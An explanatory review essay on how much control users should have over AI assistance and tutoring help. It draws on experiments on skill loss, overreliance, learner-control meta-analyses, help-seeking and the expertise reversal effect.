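# How much control users should have over AI assistance without weakening their own judgment

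## What users can control in an AI assistant, and how their judgment is measured

AI assistants answer questions, draft documents, analyse data and explain their results, and most let the user decide when to ask and what to ask for. Under user control, the user chooses whether and when help arrives, what form it takes and how detailed it is, whereas under system control these are set by the software or by the people who configured it. The difference matters for learning because people often build a skill by doing the work that an assistant can take over.

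A junior analyst might have to explain to her manager why a company's profit margin fell last quarter. She has the accounts and an AI assistant. She can ask the assistant for a hint about which cost line to check first, an explanation of how to separate the effect of prices from the effect of volumes, or the finished analysis. Each would help her produce the report, but they would leave her with very different amounts of work to do herself. If the assistant has treated a one-off charge as a running cost, she will probably notice only if she understands the method.

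### The choices inside "control"

The analyst decides whether to ask the assistant for help and when, such as before she opens the accounts or after an hour without progress. She also decides whether to take a hint, a worked example or an answer, and how fully the assistant explains it. Her employer can restrict these choices by setting the assistant to withhold finished analyses from trainees, and can decide whether to let her turn this guardrail off.

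Experiments give users different combinations of these decisions. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), people solved Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides blocks to free a car. One group pressed a button to get help. Another group decided before each puzzle how long they would have to be idle before help came and how many moves it would show them. Both groups controlled the timing, but the second had to commit in advance. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) varied control over the form of help. Some physics students could choose between hints, explanations of concepts and extra practice problems. Others could only name the topic or question that troubled them, and the system picked the form. A result about timing may not hold for form, so a claim that "control" helps or harms means little unless the reader knows which decision users controlled.

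In *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?*, Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026) propose the Agency Allocation Framework, which treats agency as authority over particular decisions, meaning the power to start, veto or override an action. To apply it, the researcher specifies the decision, who has a part in it and how the system arranges the options. The researcher also specifies what counts as evidence, who answers for mistakes and the period over which to judge the results.

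The way options are arranged can shift control without taking away anyone's rights. Borchers and his co-authors use the example of a learner who gets stuck in a tutoring program. A prominent hint button, or hints that appear by default after repeated errors, can steer the learner toward accepting the system's help, which shifts effective control away from the learner. If the learner has to take a deliberate step to ask for a hint, more of the decision stays with them. Either way, the learner is free to ignore the hint. Options outside the program, such as a textbook or a teacher, do not appear on the screen. The analyst is in the same position if a button offering to complete the analysis sits beside every blank spreadsheet.

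That example is an argument, and the framework includes no measurement of how much a button changes what people do. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a small measurement for a related feature, the number of points users lose each time they ask for help. Participants solved logic puzzles for points and could ask for help at any time. Those who lost 0.1 points per request asked 6.67 times on average, and those who lost 0.18 points asked 3.33 times. Both groups were equally free to ask, but the difference passed only a lenient statistical test, so it is suggestive at best.

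### Performance with the AI and without it

Whether control helps the analyst depends on the outcome measured. Assisted performance is the quality of her work while the assistant is available, and unassisted performance is the quality of her later work without it. Her ability to catch the assistant's errors is a third outcome, because she may do good work with a reliable tool and still not notice when it makes a mistake.

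*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that assisted and unassisted performance can differ. It reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 adults worked through twelve fraction problems of increasing difficulty. A randomly selected group had a GPT-5 chat assistant in a sidebar, while the control group worked alone. The assistant had been given every problem and solution beforehand, so a user could type "answer?" and get the correct result. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three final problems.

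Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on correct answers and there was no penalty for a wrong guess, so the researchers treated a skip as a decision to stop trying and used the skip rate to measure persistence. The second experiment repeated the fraction task with 667 people and added a pretest. The third replaced fractions with reading-comprehension questions in the style of the SAT, the American college admission test. Its 201 participants had five questions with the assistant, then three without it.

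While they had the assistant, its users solved more problems than the control group in all three experiments, but they solved fewer of the final problems.

| Experiment (people analysed) | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Gap | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions (307) | 57% | 73% | −0.42 sd | 20% | 11% | +0.25 sd |
| 2: fractions (585) | 71% | 77% | −0.19 sd | 10% | 7% | +0.10 sd, not significant |
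| 3: reading (168) | 76% | 89% | −0.42 sd | 8% | 1% | +0.42 sd |

A gap in standard deviations (sd) is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. In the first experiment, the solve rates differed by 16 percentage points and individual scores typically lay about 38 points from their group's average, so the gap was 16/38, or 0.42 sd. Readers can use this unit to compare results on a fraction test with chess ratings or exam marks, but it does not show whether a gap of that size matters in practice.

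The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, whose members could pass using the assistant's answers. The AI group therefore kept weak solvers of the kind the control group lost. The second experiment screened everyone on three easy problems before the assistant appeared, and the gap in solve rates fell to 0.19 sd, which is the better estimate for fractions. The evidence on persistence is more mixed. Skipping clearly rose for reading, but the rise for fractions was not distinguishable from chance in the second experiment.

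The averages combine people who used the assistant in very different ways. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group reported mainly asking for answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group, and the few who had not used the assistant solved 89 percent. These groups had similar pretest scores, but participants chose how to use the assistant, and someone who wanted to finish quickly might both ask for answers and skip the last problems. The comparison therefore cannot show that asking for answers caused the decline.

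Wu and colleagues found a similar result with logic puzzles. The 124 people they analysed put six objects in order from five clues, first alone, then for twenty minutes in which two of the three groups could ask for help, then alone again. Each request revealed the correct place of one object. In the last stage, people who had used help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Forecasts of this final performance based on the middle stage were too high for those who had used help and too low for the rest. A manager who judged the analyst by her assisted reports might likewise overestimate how well she would work alone.

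Wu and colleagues also found that the number of requests did not predict improvement once they had accounted for initial ability and independent effort. The share of time a person spent on a puzzle before asking did predict improvement. This too is a correlation, but it fits the pattern among Liu's hint-seekers that two people can make the same number of requests and do very different amounts of thinking.

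Both experiments were short and tested people minutes after the help ended. They show an immediate negative effect, but neither measured whether it lasts for weeks or grows with daily use.

### Catching the assistant's errors

In both of those experiments the help was correct by design, so participants had no mistakes to find. Other studies examine what people do with advice that may be wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 of them. It defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice.

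Neither trust questionnaires nor the rate at which people agree with the AI measures users' judgment. If an analyst's assistant is right 95 percent of the time and she accepts everything unread, her work will be 95 percent correct, but she will catch none of the errors.

One remedy is to record what people think before they see the advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) did this in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw the suggestions of two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. The researchers compared the first and final answers to count both kinds of mistake. Teams passed up a correct suggestion (underreliance) in 3.9 percent of opportunities and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7 percent. When one of the AI teammates repeated the team's own wrong answer, underreliance rose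 to 64.5 percent, and the strongest teams were especially prone to it. The low overall rates may partly reflect the setting. The players were experts who had already committed to an answer, and the AI teammates' accuracy ranged from 30 to 80 percent, which gave players good reason to stay alert.

Researchers can also plant errors in the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five tasks and reported whether they saw any mistakes. Three of the tasks contained inserted mistakes. Without the two clean tasks, a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score. People were generally less accurate on the flawed tasks than on the clean ones.

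AI assistance can improve people's performance without measurably improving their ability to catch the model's errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people who worked alone with people who saw a model's two leading candidate answers, on questions where the model's confidence was low. Seeing the candidates raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, but the smaller gain was not statistically significant. An average over all the questions would have made the tool look useful and hidden how little it helped when the model was wrong.

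### The assistance dilemma and a fair test of control

Withholding help also has drawbacks. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study computer tutors, named the question of when instruction should give or withhold help the "assistance dilemma". According to LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, less help makes students construct knowledge for themselves but may leave them floundering, frustrated and wasting time. More help gives them information they would not have found alone, but may reduce their engagement or keep lasting memories from forming. Koedinger and Aleven proposed looking for the best level of help for a given goal and state of knowledge, and did not expect more or less help to be better in general. The best level changes as people learn, because support that helps beginners can hinder those who know more (the expertise reversal effect).

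At work, learning may not be a goal. If the analyst will never examine a profit margin again, she can take the finished analysis without losing a skill she needs. The dilemma arises when she or her employer will need that skill later.

How much help is best and who should decide are separate questions, but many experiments vary the amount of help and the user's control over it at the same time. In Liu's experiment, one group could use an AI assistant as they liked and the control group had no assistant. The result therefore concerns access to AI, and it remains unclear whether the same people would have done better if the system had chosen for them. The chess experiment described in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* comes closer to separating the two questions, because both groups received automatic tips and only one had a button for extra help. But the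 button still gave that group more help as well as more choice.

A yoked design removes this difference by pairing each person who chooses with a partner who receives exactly what that person chose. *An In Vivo Study of Self-Regulated Study Sequencing in Introductory Psychology Courses* used this design with real students. One group picked the concept and story of each next practice problem. Each student in the other group was matched on pretest score with a student in the first group and worked through the sequence that student had picked. Partners did the same number of problems of each type in the same order, so they differed only in who had chosen the problems.

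*Self-controlled practice and nudging during structural learning of a novel control interface* explains how to read such a comparison. Suppose people who choose their own practice do better than people on a random schedule. If their yoked partners do equally well, the choosers found a better sequence, which could help anyone. If the partners do worse, the benefit came from having the choice. If the choosers do no better than the random group, there is no benefit to explain.

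In a yoked experiment on AI help, an analyst chooses when to get a hint, and her partner gets the same hint at the same minute. The analyst is stuck at that point, but the partner may be doing fine. The analyst could then do better because the help came when she needed it, and the act of choosing might have added nothing. To learn whether users should decide when they get help, an experiment also needs a group for whom a competent system picks the moment, because that is the alternative a designer can actually build.

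### From a request for help to oversight

The analyst's choice this afternoon can affect her ability to catch an error next year. She first judges whether she needs help, using metacognitive monitoring, her running sense of what she knows and does not know. She then chooses when to get help, in what form and in how much depth. Her choice determines which part of the work she does and which part she skips. The part she does gives her practice, which over time affects what she can do alone. She draws on that skill when she has to decide whether the assistant's next analysis is sound. If she misjudges her need for help at the start, she may therefore be less able to catch the assistant's errors later, even if every report along the way looks good.

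Liu and colleagues suggest two further effects, which their experiments did not test. Quick answers may change people's idea of how long a task should take, so that unaided work feels more laborious, and people who seldom struggle alone may never find out what they are capable of. Either effect would make the analyst quicker to ask for help the next time and worse at judging whether she needs it.

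The least certain inference is that being skilled at a task makes people better at overseeing an AI that does it. INSEAD Knowledge warns that junior staff who habitually defer to AI on difficult cases may lack the reasoning they need when a system fails. That is plausible, but producing an analysis and finding the flaw in someone else's are different tasks. The trivia teams with the most knowledge were also among the most likely to keep a wrong answer after an AI agreed with it.

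## What happens when learners steer computer-based teaching

Researchers have studied user control of teaching programs since the end of the 1950s, comparing learners who steer the program with learners who follow the path it sets. Education researchers call the first arrangement learner control and the second program control, which is a form of system control. Depending on the program, learners might set the pace, change the order of the topics, skip a lesson or decide how much to practise.

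The argument for learner control is that learners have information the program lacks, such as which topic they mastered last year and which example has just confused them. They can spend their time where they need it, and having a choice may make them more willing to work. The argument against it is that people new to a subject often cannot tell what they have failed to understand.

Several teams have combined the results of these experiments in meta-analyses. On average, learner control has made almost no difference to how much people learn.

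### What the meta-analyses found

*A Meta-Analysis of Learner Control* (Parsons, 1991) found that students with more control scored 0.04 standard deviations lower on the final test than students with less. Typically, one group controlled four features of the program and the other controlled two, and both used it for a single session of a little under an hour. Few of the experiments compared control with no control at all.

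Niemiec, Sikorski and Walberg (1996), in *Learner-Control Effects*, pooled 24 studies and called the average effect of learner control "small and negative", concluding that the average student would be slightly better off without it. A later meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Objective Learner Control in Web-based Instruction* (2016), gives their result as −0.41 standard deviations. That would be more than a small effect, since it would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 34th percentile.

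The figure of −0.41 is almost certainly an error. The same article gives average effects by age group: +0.07 sd in nine studies of elementary school students, +0.28 in four of high school students and −0.23 in twelve of college students. An overall average cannot be lower than the lowest group average. Weighting the three groups by their number of studies gives −0.04, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point. The blog post *Student Control* also points to an error. It says the education researcher John Hattie got an effect of 0.04 for student control by combining Niemiec's result with another meta-analysis, for which he used 0.10. If he took a simple average, Niemiec's figure was about −0.02.

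These early experiments used primitive software, and better programs might have made control more useful. Karich, Burns and Maki (2014), in *Updated Meta-Analysis of Learner Control Within Educational Technology*, looked for such a change in studies published between 1996 and 2012. Eighteen studies met their criteria and supplied 29 effects, which averaged 0.05 sd in favour of learner control. The studies covered 3,618 learners, according to Clearing House Unterricht's *Ist Lernsoftware wirklich effektiver, wenn SchülerInnen den Lernprozess selbst in die Hand* (2017), a German review of this work for teachers. A program counted as learner-controlled if the learner decided at least one thing, such as the pace, the order or the number of exercises, so the category included very different programs.

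The 2016 meta-analysis drew on 62 separate samples, all of adults. Learner control had almost no effect on tests of knowledge (−0.03 sd) and a small positive effect on tests of skill (0.18 sd). In *Costs and Benefits of More Learner Freedom*, Carolan, Hutchins and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in adult training for a US Army research project, with no difference overall but better results for cognitive skills than for recall of facts. One possible reason is that people practising a skill can see whether a step worked and replay a demonstration until it does, but they can't work out what to study next from a poor score on a multiple-choice test. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

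Even the small positive averages may be too high, since journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Research on movement skills shows this risk. Many experiments reported that people learn better when they control their own practice, but McKay and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature*, corrected for selective publication and estimated the benefit at 0.11 standard deviations. After further checks, they judged that it could not be distinguished from zero.

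### Which kinds of control help, and whom

The average effect could be near zero because control helped some learners and harmed others by about the same amount, or because it made no difference to anyone. The first explanation fits the evidence better. In the 2016 meta-analysis, chance and imprecise tests accounted for only about a third of the variation among the results for knowledge. The rest presumably came from real differences between the programs, the learners or the kinds of control.

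To look for those differences, the researchers divided control into nine types, five of which had enough data to test. For each of the five, they compared the average result of studies that offered that type of control with the average of studies that did not. The table also includes pace, which they could not test.

| Type of control | What the learner decides | Knowledge | Skill | Satisfaction |
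|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | Whether to leave out standard material | Moderate gain | Moderate gain | Small loss |
| Supplement | Whether to add optional material | Little or none | Little or none | Small loss |
| Sequence | The order of the material | Little or none | Little or none | Small gain |
| Practice | Whether to do exercises and tests | Small gain | Small gain (one study) | Large gain (two studies) |
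| Guidance | What to do after feedback | Small gain, once flawed studies are removed | Small loss | Small gain |
| Pace | How long to spend on each part | Not testable | Not testable | Not testable |

A "small" difference here is at least 0.16 standard deviations, and a "moderate" one is at least 0.28. These comparisons can only suggest what each type of control does, because about 97 percent of the studies gave learners at least two types together. Every study of skipping also gave learners at least two other types of control, which may account for part of the apparent benefit of skipping.

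The effect of controlling pace was impossible to test because nearly all learners controlled it. Anyone reading a web page can linger or rush, whichever group they are in. An earlier meta-analysis of adults by Kraiger and Jerden (2007) reported a benefit of 0.34 sd when learners controlled pace or navigation, and none when they controlled content. But it combined pace and navigation in one category, so it cannot show which of them helped.

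When learners control the content of a lesson, how much they use depends on where they start. *What does the Literature Say about the Effectiveness of Learner Control* (Lunts, 2008) describes an experiment by Crooks and colleagues with 128 education students. Some students began with a full program and could leave out the optional parts, while others began with a short program and could add the same parts. Those who began with the full program kept 83 percent of the optional material, while those who began with the short one added 56 percent. The two groups' final test scores did not differ. In a similar experiment with 202 students, however, Schnackenberg and Sullivan found that the fuller program led to higher scores.

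Control over feedback is the closest of these types to control over AI help. The 2016 meta-analysis separated the choice of whether to see feedback from the choice of what to do about it, which earlier researchers had often combined. When learners had to see their feedback but could choose what to do about it, they gained about 0.17 sd in nine studies. When they could also decline to see it, they lost 0.48 sd. Only two studies tested this, so the estimate is uncertain. A loss is plausible, though, because someone who has misunderstood a topic has little reason to check whether her answer is right.

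The evidence on age is contradictory. Niemiec and colleagues noted that several earlier reviews found learner control less effective for younger and less able students, but in their own results, college students did worst. *Review Casts Doubt on Importance of Learner Control in Computerized Instruction* (Kurtz, 2014) reports that Karich's team also found larger benefits in schools than in colleges. The subject taught doesn't reliably predict the effect either. The average effect was close to zero in mathematics, science and computing. It was 0.42 standard deviations in social studies and history, but that average comes from only two studies.

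What learners already know may matter more. Clearing House Unterricht describes an experiment in which Kopcha and Sullivan used a computer program to teach fifth and sixth graders to add and subtract positive and negative whole numbers. One version let the children skip examples and exercises, and the other did not. The researchers also asked each child which kind of program they preferred. Children who already knew a good deal were better at judging which version would suit them. Those who knew little learned most when they could not skip anything.

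This result helps explain how skipping could look useful for adults and harmful for some children. Skipping material saves time for learners who already know it, but those who wrongly think they know it miss lessons they need.

The experiments probably make learner control look less useful than it could be, for two reasons. First, tests of learning don't measure time saved. Lunts describes a study of 44 nursing students in which those who controlled the program finished sooner and remembered as much as the others. Second, most experiments were brief. In the 2016 meta-analysis, about three quarters of the studies that reported a duration used a single session or less. Experiments this short cannot test the instructional designer David Merrill's 1975 argument that control might harm learning at first but help once people had learned to use it.

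### Why people misjudge what they know

A child who skips an exercise and an analyst who asks an AI assistant for a finished report both rely on their own judgment of how well they understand something. This judgment, called metacognitive monitoring, is least reliable when they can already see the answer.

The psychologists Asher Koriat and Robert Bjork explained why in a 2005 paper on illusions of competence. People usually judge how well they have learned something while they are looking at it, but they can't see the answer during a test. They can therefore mistake the ease of recognising an answer for the ability to produce it. Someone who studies the words "cheese" and "cheddar" side by side finds the connection obvious and expects to remember the pair. If she later sees only "cheese", she may think of "mouse" or "cake" instead.

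An AI assistant can create this illusion for whole arguments and calculations. An analyst who reads a clear explanation of how prices and volumes affected the profit margin may follow every line and conclude that she could have written it. She could test this by analysing another quarter without the assistant. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that students consequently give high ratings to the features that teach them least, such as immediate answers and smooth conversation. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a related mechanism. Difficulty normally prompts people to stop and check their understanding, and an instant, fluent answer removes that cue, especially for beginners.

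The least skilled people may also judge their own skill least accurately. In a 1999 study by Justin Kruger and David Dunning, students who scored in the bottom quarter placed themselves, on average, at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high. Part of this gap is statistical, because people at the bottom of a scale have far more room to overestimate themselves than to underestimate themselves. Even so, learners who need help do not reliably notice that they need it.

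### Misjudging performance and time with AI

In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use an AI assistant to solve 20 logic problems from the admission test for American law schools. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population that had taken the test without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), Fernandes's team also tried paying people for accurate estimates, but the estimates did not improve.

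That experiment concerned assisted performance, but for learning, the more important judgment is how well learners would do without help. Maier and colleagues cite a field experiment in which high school students practised mathematics with unrestricted access to ChatGPT. The students did better during practice but worse on the later exam, and they did not recognise that their performance had declined.

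People also misjudge how often they use AI and how much time it saves. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 2,691 people and 24 short tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist or adding 27 and 56. One group said whether they would rather do each task alone or with AI, and chose AI for 33 percent of the tasks. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it for 47 percent. The gap was wider on the easier tasks, with 20 percent predicted and 38 percent observed. Because the two groups contained different people, the result shows that the average prediction was too low but not which individuals misjudged themselves.

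In their second experiment, Yu's team asked some people to estimate how long the tasks would take with and without AI, then timed others who were randomly assigned to work with or without it. The first group expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but the measured saving was 7.5 seconds, too small to distinguish from chance. On the easier tasks, the chatbot made people about ten seconds slower because writing a request and reading the reply took longer than doing the work. The estimates for working alone were fairly accurate, but people expected work with AI to take half as long as it did.

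Trying the chatbot did not correct this mistake, and within a single session it made people's judgment worse. A third experiment randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI on later tasks. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5 percent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had started alone. They were also less likely to agree that the later tasks were quicker to do unaided. The effect may not last beyond the session.

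### Avoiding help and clicking through hints

Tutoring software shows in more detail how people ask for help, because it records every attempt, every request and the time between them. Much of the evidence comes from Cognitive Tutors, a family of programs for school mathematics. Students who get stuck on a step can ask for a series of hints. The early ones point to the relevant principle, and the last one practically gives the answer.

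Aleven and Koedinger examined such records from a geometry tutor in *Limitations of Student Control* (2000). Students tended to wait a long time before asking for a hint, even when they were struggling. When they did ask, they tended to skip the general hints and go straight to the most specific one. They rarely opened the program's glossary, which could have helped them work out the step themselves.

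In 2004, Ryan Baker and colleagues included the second habit in a broader category they called "gaming the system", which means exploiting the way the software responds instead of thinking about the material. Students might click through hints until the answer appears, or try one number after another until the program accepts it. Of the off-task behaviours the team observed in classrooms, gaming had by far the strongest association with poor learning. Students who often gamed the system scored substantially lower on the final test than those who never did, even after the researchers accounted for prior knowledge.

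This is a correlation, and students who are already lost may click through hints because nothing else works. It also doesn't show whether gaming is an error of judgment, since some students know that the last hint will teach them little and ask for it anyway. Students using a Cognitive Tutor had to click through several hints, including useful ones, to reach the answer, while someone using a chatbot can skip them by typing "answer?"

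### Teaching people to ask for help

If students ask for help badly because they lack a skill, it should be possible to teach them that skill. Ido Roll, Aleven and colleagues built the Help Tutor to do this and added it to a geometry tutor. The Help Tutor compared what students did with a set of rules for good help-seeking. Students should ask for a hint on an unfamiliar step, try a step first if they had probably mastered it, and take long enough to read any hint they opened. The program estimated each student's knowledge from earlier answers and displayed a message as soon as the student broke a rule. A student who clicked through the hints too quickly, for example, might get advice to slow down and read.

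Roll and colleagues reported two classroom studies in *Improving Students' Help-Seeking Skills Using Metacognitive Feedback in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2011). Both tested the Help Tutor, a program designed to improve the way students ask for help. In the first study, of 58 students, the program improved help-seeking. The second, of 67 students, added lessons on help-seeking and exercises in self-assessment. Help-seeking improved again, and the better habits lasted through the following month, when students worked on new material without the extra support. But the students did not learn more geometry, although better help-seeking was expected to improve learning.

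Maier and colleagues tried a similar idea with an AI assistant in August 2026. They recruited 704 people to practise ten fraction problems and then solve six without help. Most had an assistant that gave guidance by default and the complete answer only when explicitly asked. After each practice problem, some of these people saw a short AI-written message that described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice and suggested something to notice about their understanding. The message did not tell them how much help to ask for next.

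The messages reduced requests for complete answers from about 16.5 to 11.5 percent of the practice problems. On the final test, people who had received the messages solved about 66 percent of the problems, compared with 60 percent for those who had used the assistant without them. A group that had practised without AI solved 65 percent. The messages therefore seem to have kept people from learning less when they used the assistant, but there is no sign that they learned more than they would have without AI.

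Both effects are uncertain. Maier's team had predicted their direction in advance and used one-sided tests, which make statistical significance easier to reach. The 95 percent confidence interval for test scores included the point of no effect, and the interval for answer requests just reached it. The experiment found no clear harm from having the assistant. People who used it without messages or rewards solved 62 percent of the final problems, compared with 65 percent in the group without AI, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. One reason may be that fewer than 40 percent of these users ever asked for a complete answer.

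Participants who had asked for the answer to one problem asked for the next one 55.9 percent of the time with the messages, compared with 69.7 percent without them. The messages did not help participants predict their test scores more accurately, and their confidence was no better a guide to which answers were right. The feedback may have worked as a well-timed reminder, in which case the effect could fade once the messages stop, but the experiment ended too soon to tell.

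Maier's team also tested a points reward. A correct answer earned ten points if the person had worked alone or asked only for guidance, five after an intermediate result and one after a complete answer. People scored this way used the assistant on fewer problems, but still asked for the complete answer 63 percent of the time when they used it. The researchers found no clear fall in answer requests and no improvement on the test. Although asking for guidance did not reduce the score, the points seem to have discouraged people from using the assistant at all.

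The people who asked for the most answers tended to be the least confident in their own ability, and they also did worse on the test. Many of them probably judged correctly that they needed help, but that was not enough, because they chose a kind of help that gave them no practice.

### When learners never ask

Messages about overuse don't help learners who don't use the assistant, but an AI mentor can reach them by starting the conversation itself. A 2026 experiment by Otmani and colleagues compared reactive and proactive mentors. The Technical University of Munich's summary, *Should AI Ask First?* (2026), explains that 81 people watched a 14-minute video about Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence. One group had a reactive mentor that answered only when asked, while the other had a proactive mentor that also offered short prompts of its own.

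The researchers tried to keep the prompts from annoying learners. The mentor prompted them at natural breaks, such as the start of a new chapter, and adjusted its prompts to each learner's pretest score. If a learner paused or rewound the video, it later offered help with that passage. After any exchange, it waited before starting another.

Learners in the reactive group had to start the conversation with the mentor, and 31.8 percent never used it, compared with 8.1 percent in the proactive group. Learners exchanged an average of 10.51 messages with the proactive mentor and 2.89 with the reactive one. Those in the proactive group also attempted more answers, covered more topics and strayed less often from the subject. Those in the reactive group more often asked isolated questions or requested a summary.

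This extra activity produced no clear gain in learning. Both groups improved between the first test and the last, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. However, with 81 people, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a useful benefit of ordinary size. That threshold is larger than any of the losses Liu and colleagues measured when they took the AI away. Learners who had to ask for help reported a stronger sense of choice and control than those with the proactive mentor.

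Whether an assistant that waits to be asked harms learners depends on which learners stay silent. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) warns that reactive assistants favour people who already know how to direct their own learning, which would widen their lead over everyone else. The silent third of Otmani's reactive group may have understood the video and been right not to ask, or they may have been confused without knowing it and needed the mentor most. The published averages do not separate these two kinds of learner, but a system that decides when to step in would have to.

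## Why the right depth of explanation depends on prior knowledge

Systems that step in to help and learners who ask for help both have to decide how much explanation is needed. The best amount depends on what the learner already knows, and support meant for beginners can do harm once they know more. This is called the expertise reversal effect.

Kalyuga explains in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* that "expertise" here means knowing more than other learners about a particular kind of task, which is far short of professional mastery. The junior analyst may be an expert at reading a balance sheet and a beginner at separating the effects of prices and volumes. "Reversal" refers to a change in which kind of teaching works better, not to a loss of skill.

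### Why the same text helps one reader and burdens another

The usual explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which starts from the limits of working memory. People use working memory to hold and combine the information they are using, and it can handle only a few items at once. Long-term memory eases this limit by storing schemas, organised knowledge that lets a person treat many related items as one. Kalyuga gives the example of multiplying 25 × 25 × 4 in your head, which is much easier if you already know that 25 × 4 is 100.

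Suppose the analyst's company sold 100 units at $10 last quarter and 110 units at $9 this quarter, so revenue fell from $1,000 to $990. She wants to know how much of the change came from price and how much from volume. If she has never done this before, she must keep four numbers in mind while working out which to change and which to hold fixed. She may try combinations until something adds up. That search takes up the working memory she needs to understand why the method works, so she could find the answer and learn little from it.

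With a worked solution, she doesn't have to search for the steps. The solution shows that selling ten more units at the old price added $100, and that cutting the price by $1 on 110 units took away $110. She can think instead about the reason for each step, and if she does, she begins to build a schema that will make the next problem easier.

Her manager has done this for years and sees the four numbers as one familiar problem. An explanation with the answer gives the manager more to read and compare with a method they already know. Perhaps the manager usually counts the extra units at the new price, which splits the same $10 fall into a loss of $100 and a gain of $90. Both splits are correct, but reconciling them takes attention away from the accounts.

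This mechanism applies only to material whose parts people have to consider together. In *The Expertise Reversal Effect is a Variant of the More General Element Interactivity Effect*, Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller contrast chemical symbols with algebra. A student can learn that Cu stands for copper without knowing any other symbol, but cannot solve x − 3 = 2 by looking at each symbol alone. When people can learn the parts separately, working memory has room to spare, and the way a teacher presents them matters much less. A schema has a similar effect on complex material because it joins the parts into one. If this account is right, the depth of an assistant's explanation should make little difference to someone looking up a symbol or a date, and much more to someone learning a method.

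Motivation may also play a part. Extra support can make a beginner feel capable but a more advanced learner feel controlled or bored. The two explanations are compatible, and both predict that knowledgeable people will do worse when they have to go through the basics.

### When the benefit disappears and when it reverses

In a full reversal, beginners learn more with support and knowledgeable learners learn more without it. In a partial reversal, beginners still benefit from support, but knowledgeable learners do about as well either way. An assistant that explains everything to everyone therefore wastes knowledgeable users' time if the reversal is partial, and also makes them learn less if it is full.

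Chen and his co-authors argue that a small gap in knowledge between learners tends to produce a partial reversal, while a larger gap is more likely to produce a full one. Kalyuga also notes that the effect often stops short of reversing outside the laboratory.

It can be hard to tell which kind has occurred. In one experiment, psychology students kept learning journals for a semester, some with prompts suggesting what to write about. The prompts helped at first, but two articles that cite the same publication differ on what happened by the end of the semester. Chen and colleagues report that the advantage had reversed. Kalyuga reports that the two groups then learned equally well, although students with prompts were less motivated and put in less effort.

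Other results leave the question open. According to *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism*, worked examples helped learners by improving how well they explained the steps to themselves. The benefit was greatest for people who knew little and vanished for those who knew a lot. The results did not establish whether the knowledgeable learners would have done better solving problems themselves. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples*, a study of primary school science, cites research with the opposite pattern, in which worked examples on mathematical argument were particularly effective for students with more prior knowledge, perhaps because these students could better pick out what was relevant.

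### Explaining Shakespeare to students and experts

Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler (2009) found one of the clearest full reversals in *Expertise reversal effect in using explanatory notes for readers of Shakespearean text*. They used the speech in which Othello deliberates over killing his wife, Desdemona. One version contained only Shakespeare's words, and the other added a plain modern explanation of old words and metaphors after each line.

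The researchers gave the speech to 20 tenth-grade students in Sydney who did not know *Othello* and, in a separate experiment, to 22 experts (actors, directors, teachers and academics who had recently worked with the play). In each experiment, they used a test of knowledge about the play to form two groups with equal average scores, then gave each group a different version of the speech. Everyone had seven minutes to read it at least twice. They then rated how difficult it had been and answered ten questions, some about details in a line or two and others about the speech as a whole.

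| Average result | Students with notes | Students without | Experts with notes | Experts without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (1 to 9) | 3.70 | 5.40 | 6.55 | 1.73 |
| Questions on details (out of 10) | 5.50 | 3.20 | 6.00 | 8.36 |
| Questions on the whole speech (out of 12) | 5.40 | 3.40 | 4.91 | 9.55 |

The notes made the speech easier for the students and raised their scores, but made it harder for the experts and lowered theirs. A third experiment, with another 20 students and a speech from *Romeo and Juliet*, also found that notes helped beginners. Students with notes scored 4.80 out of 13 on details, compared with 2.90 for those without, and 3.80 out of 16 on the whole speech, compared with 2.00.

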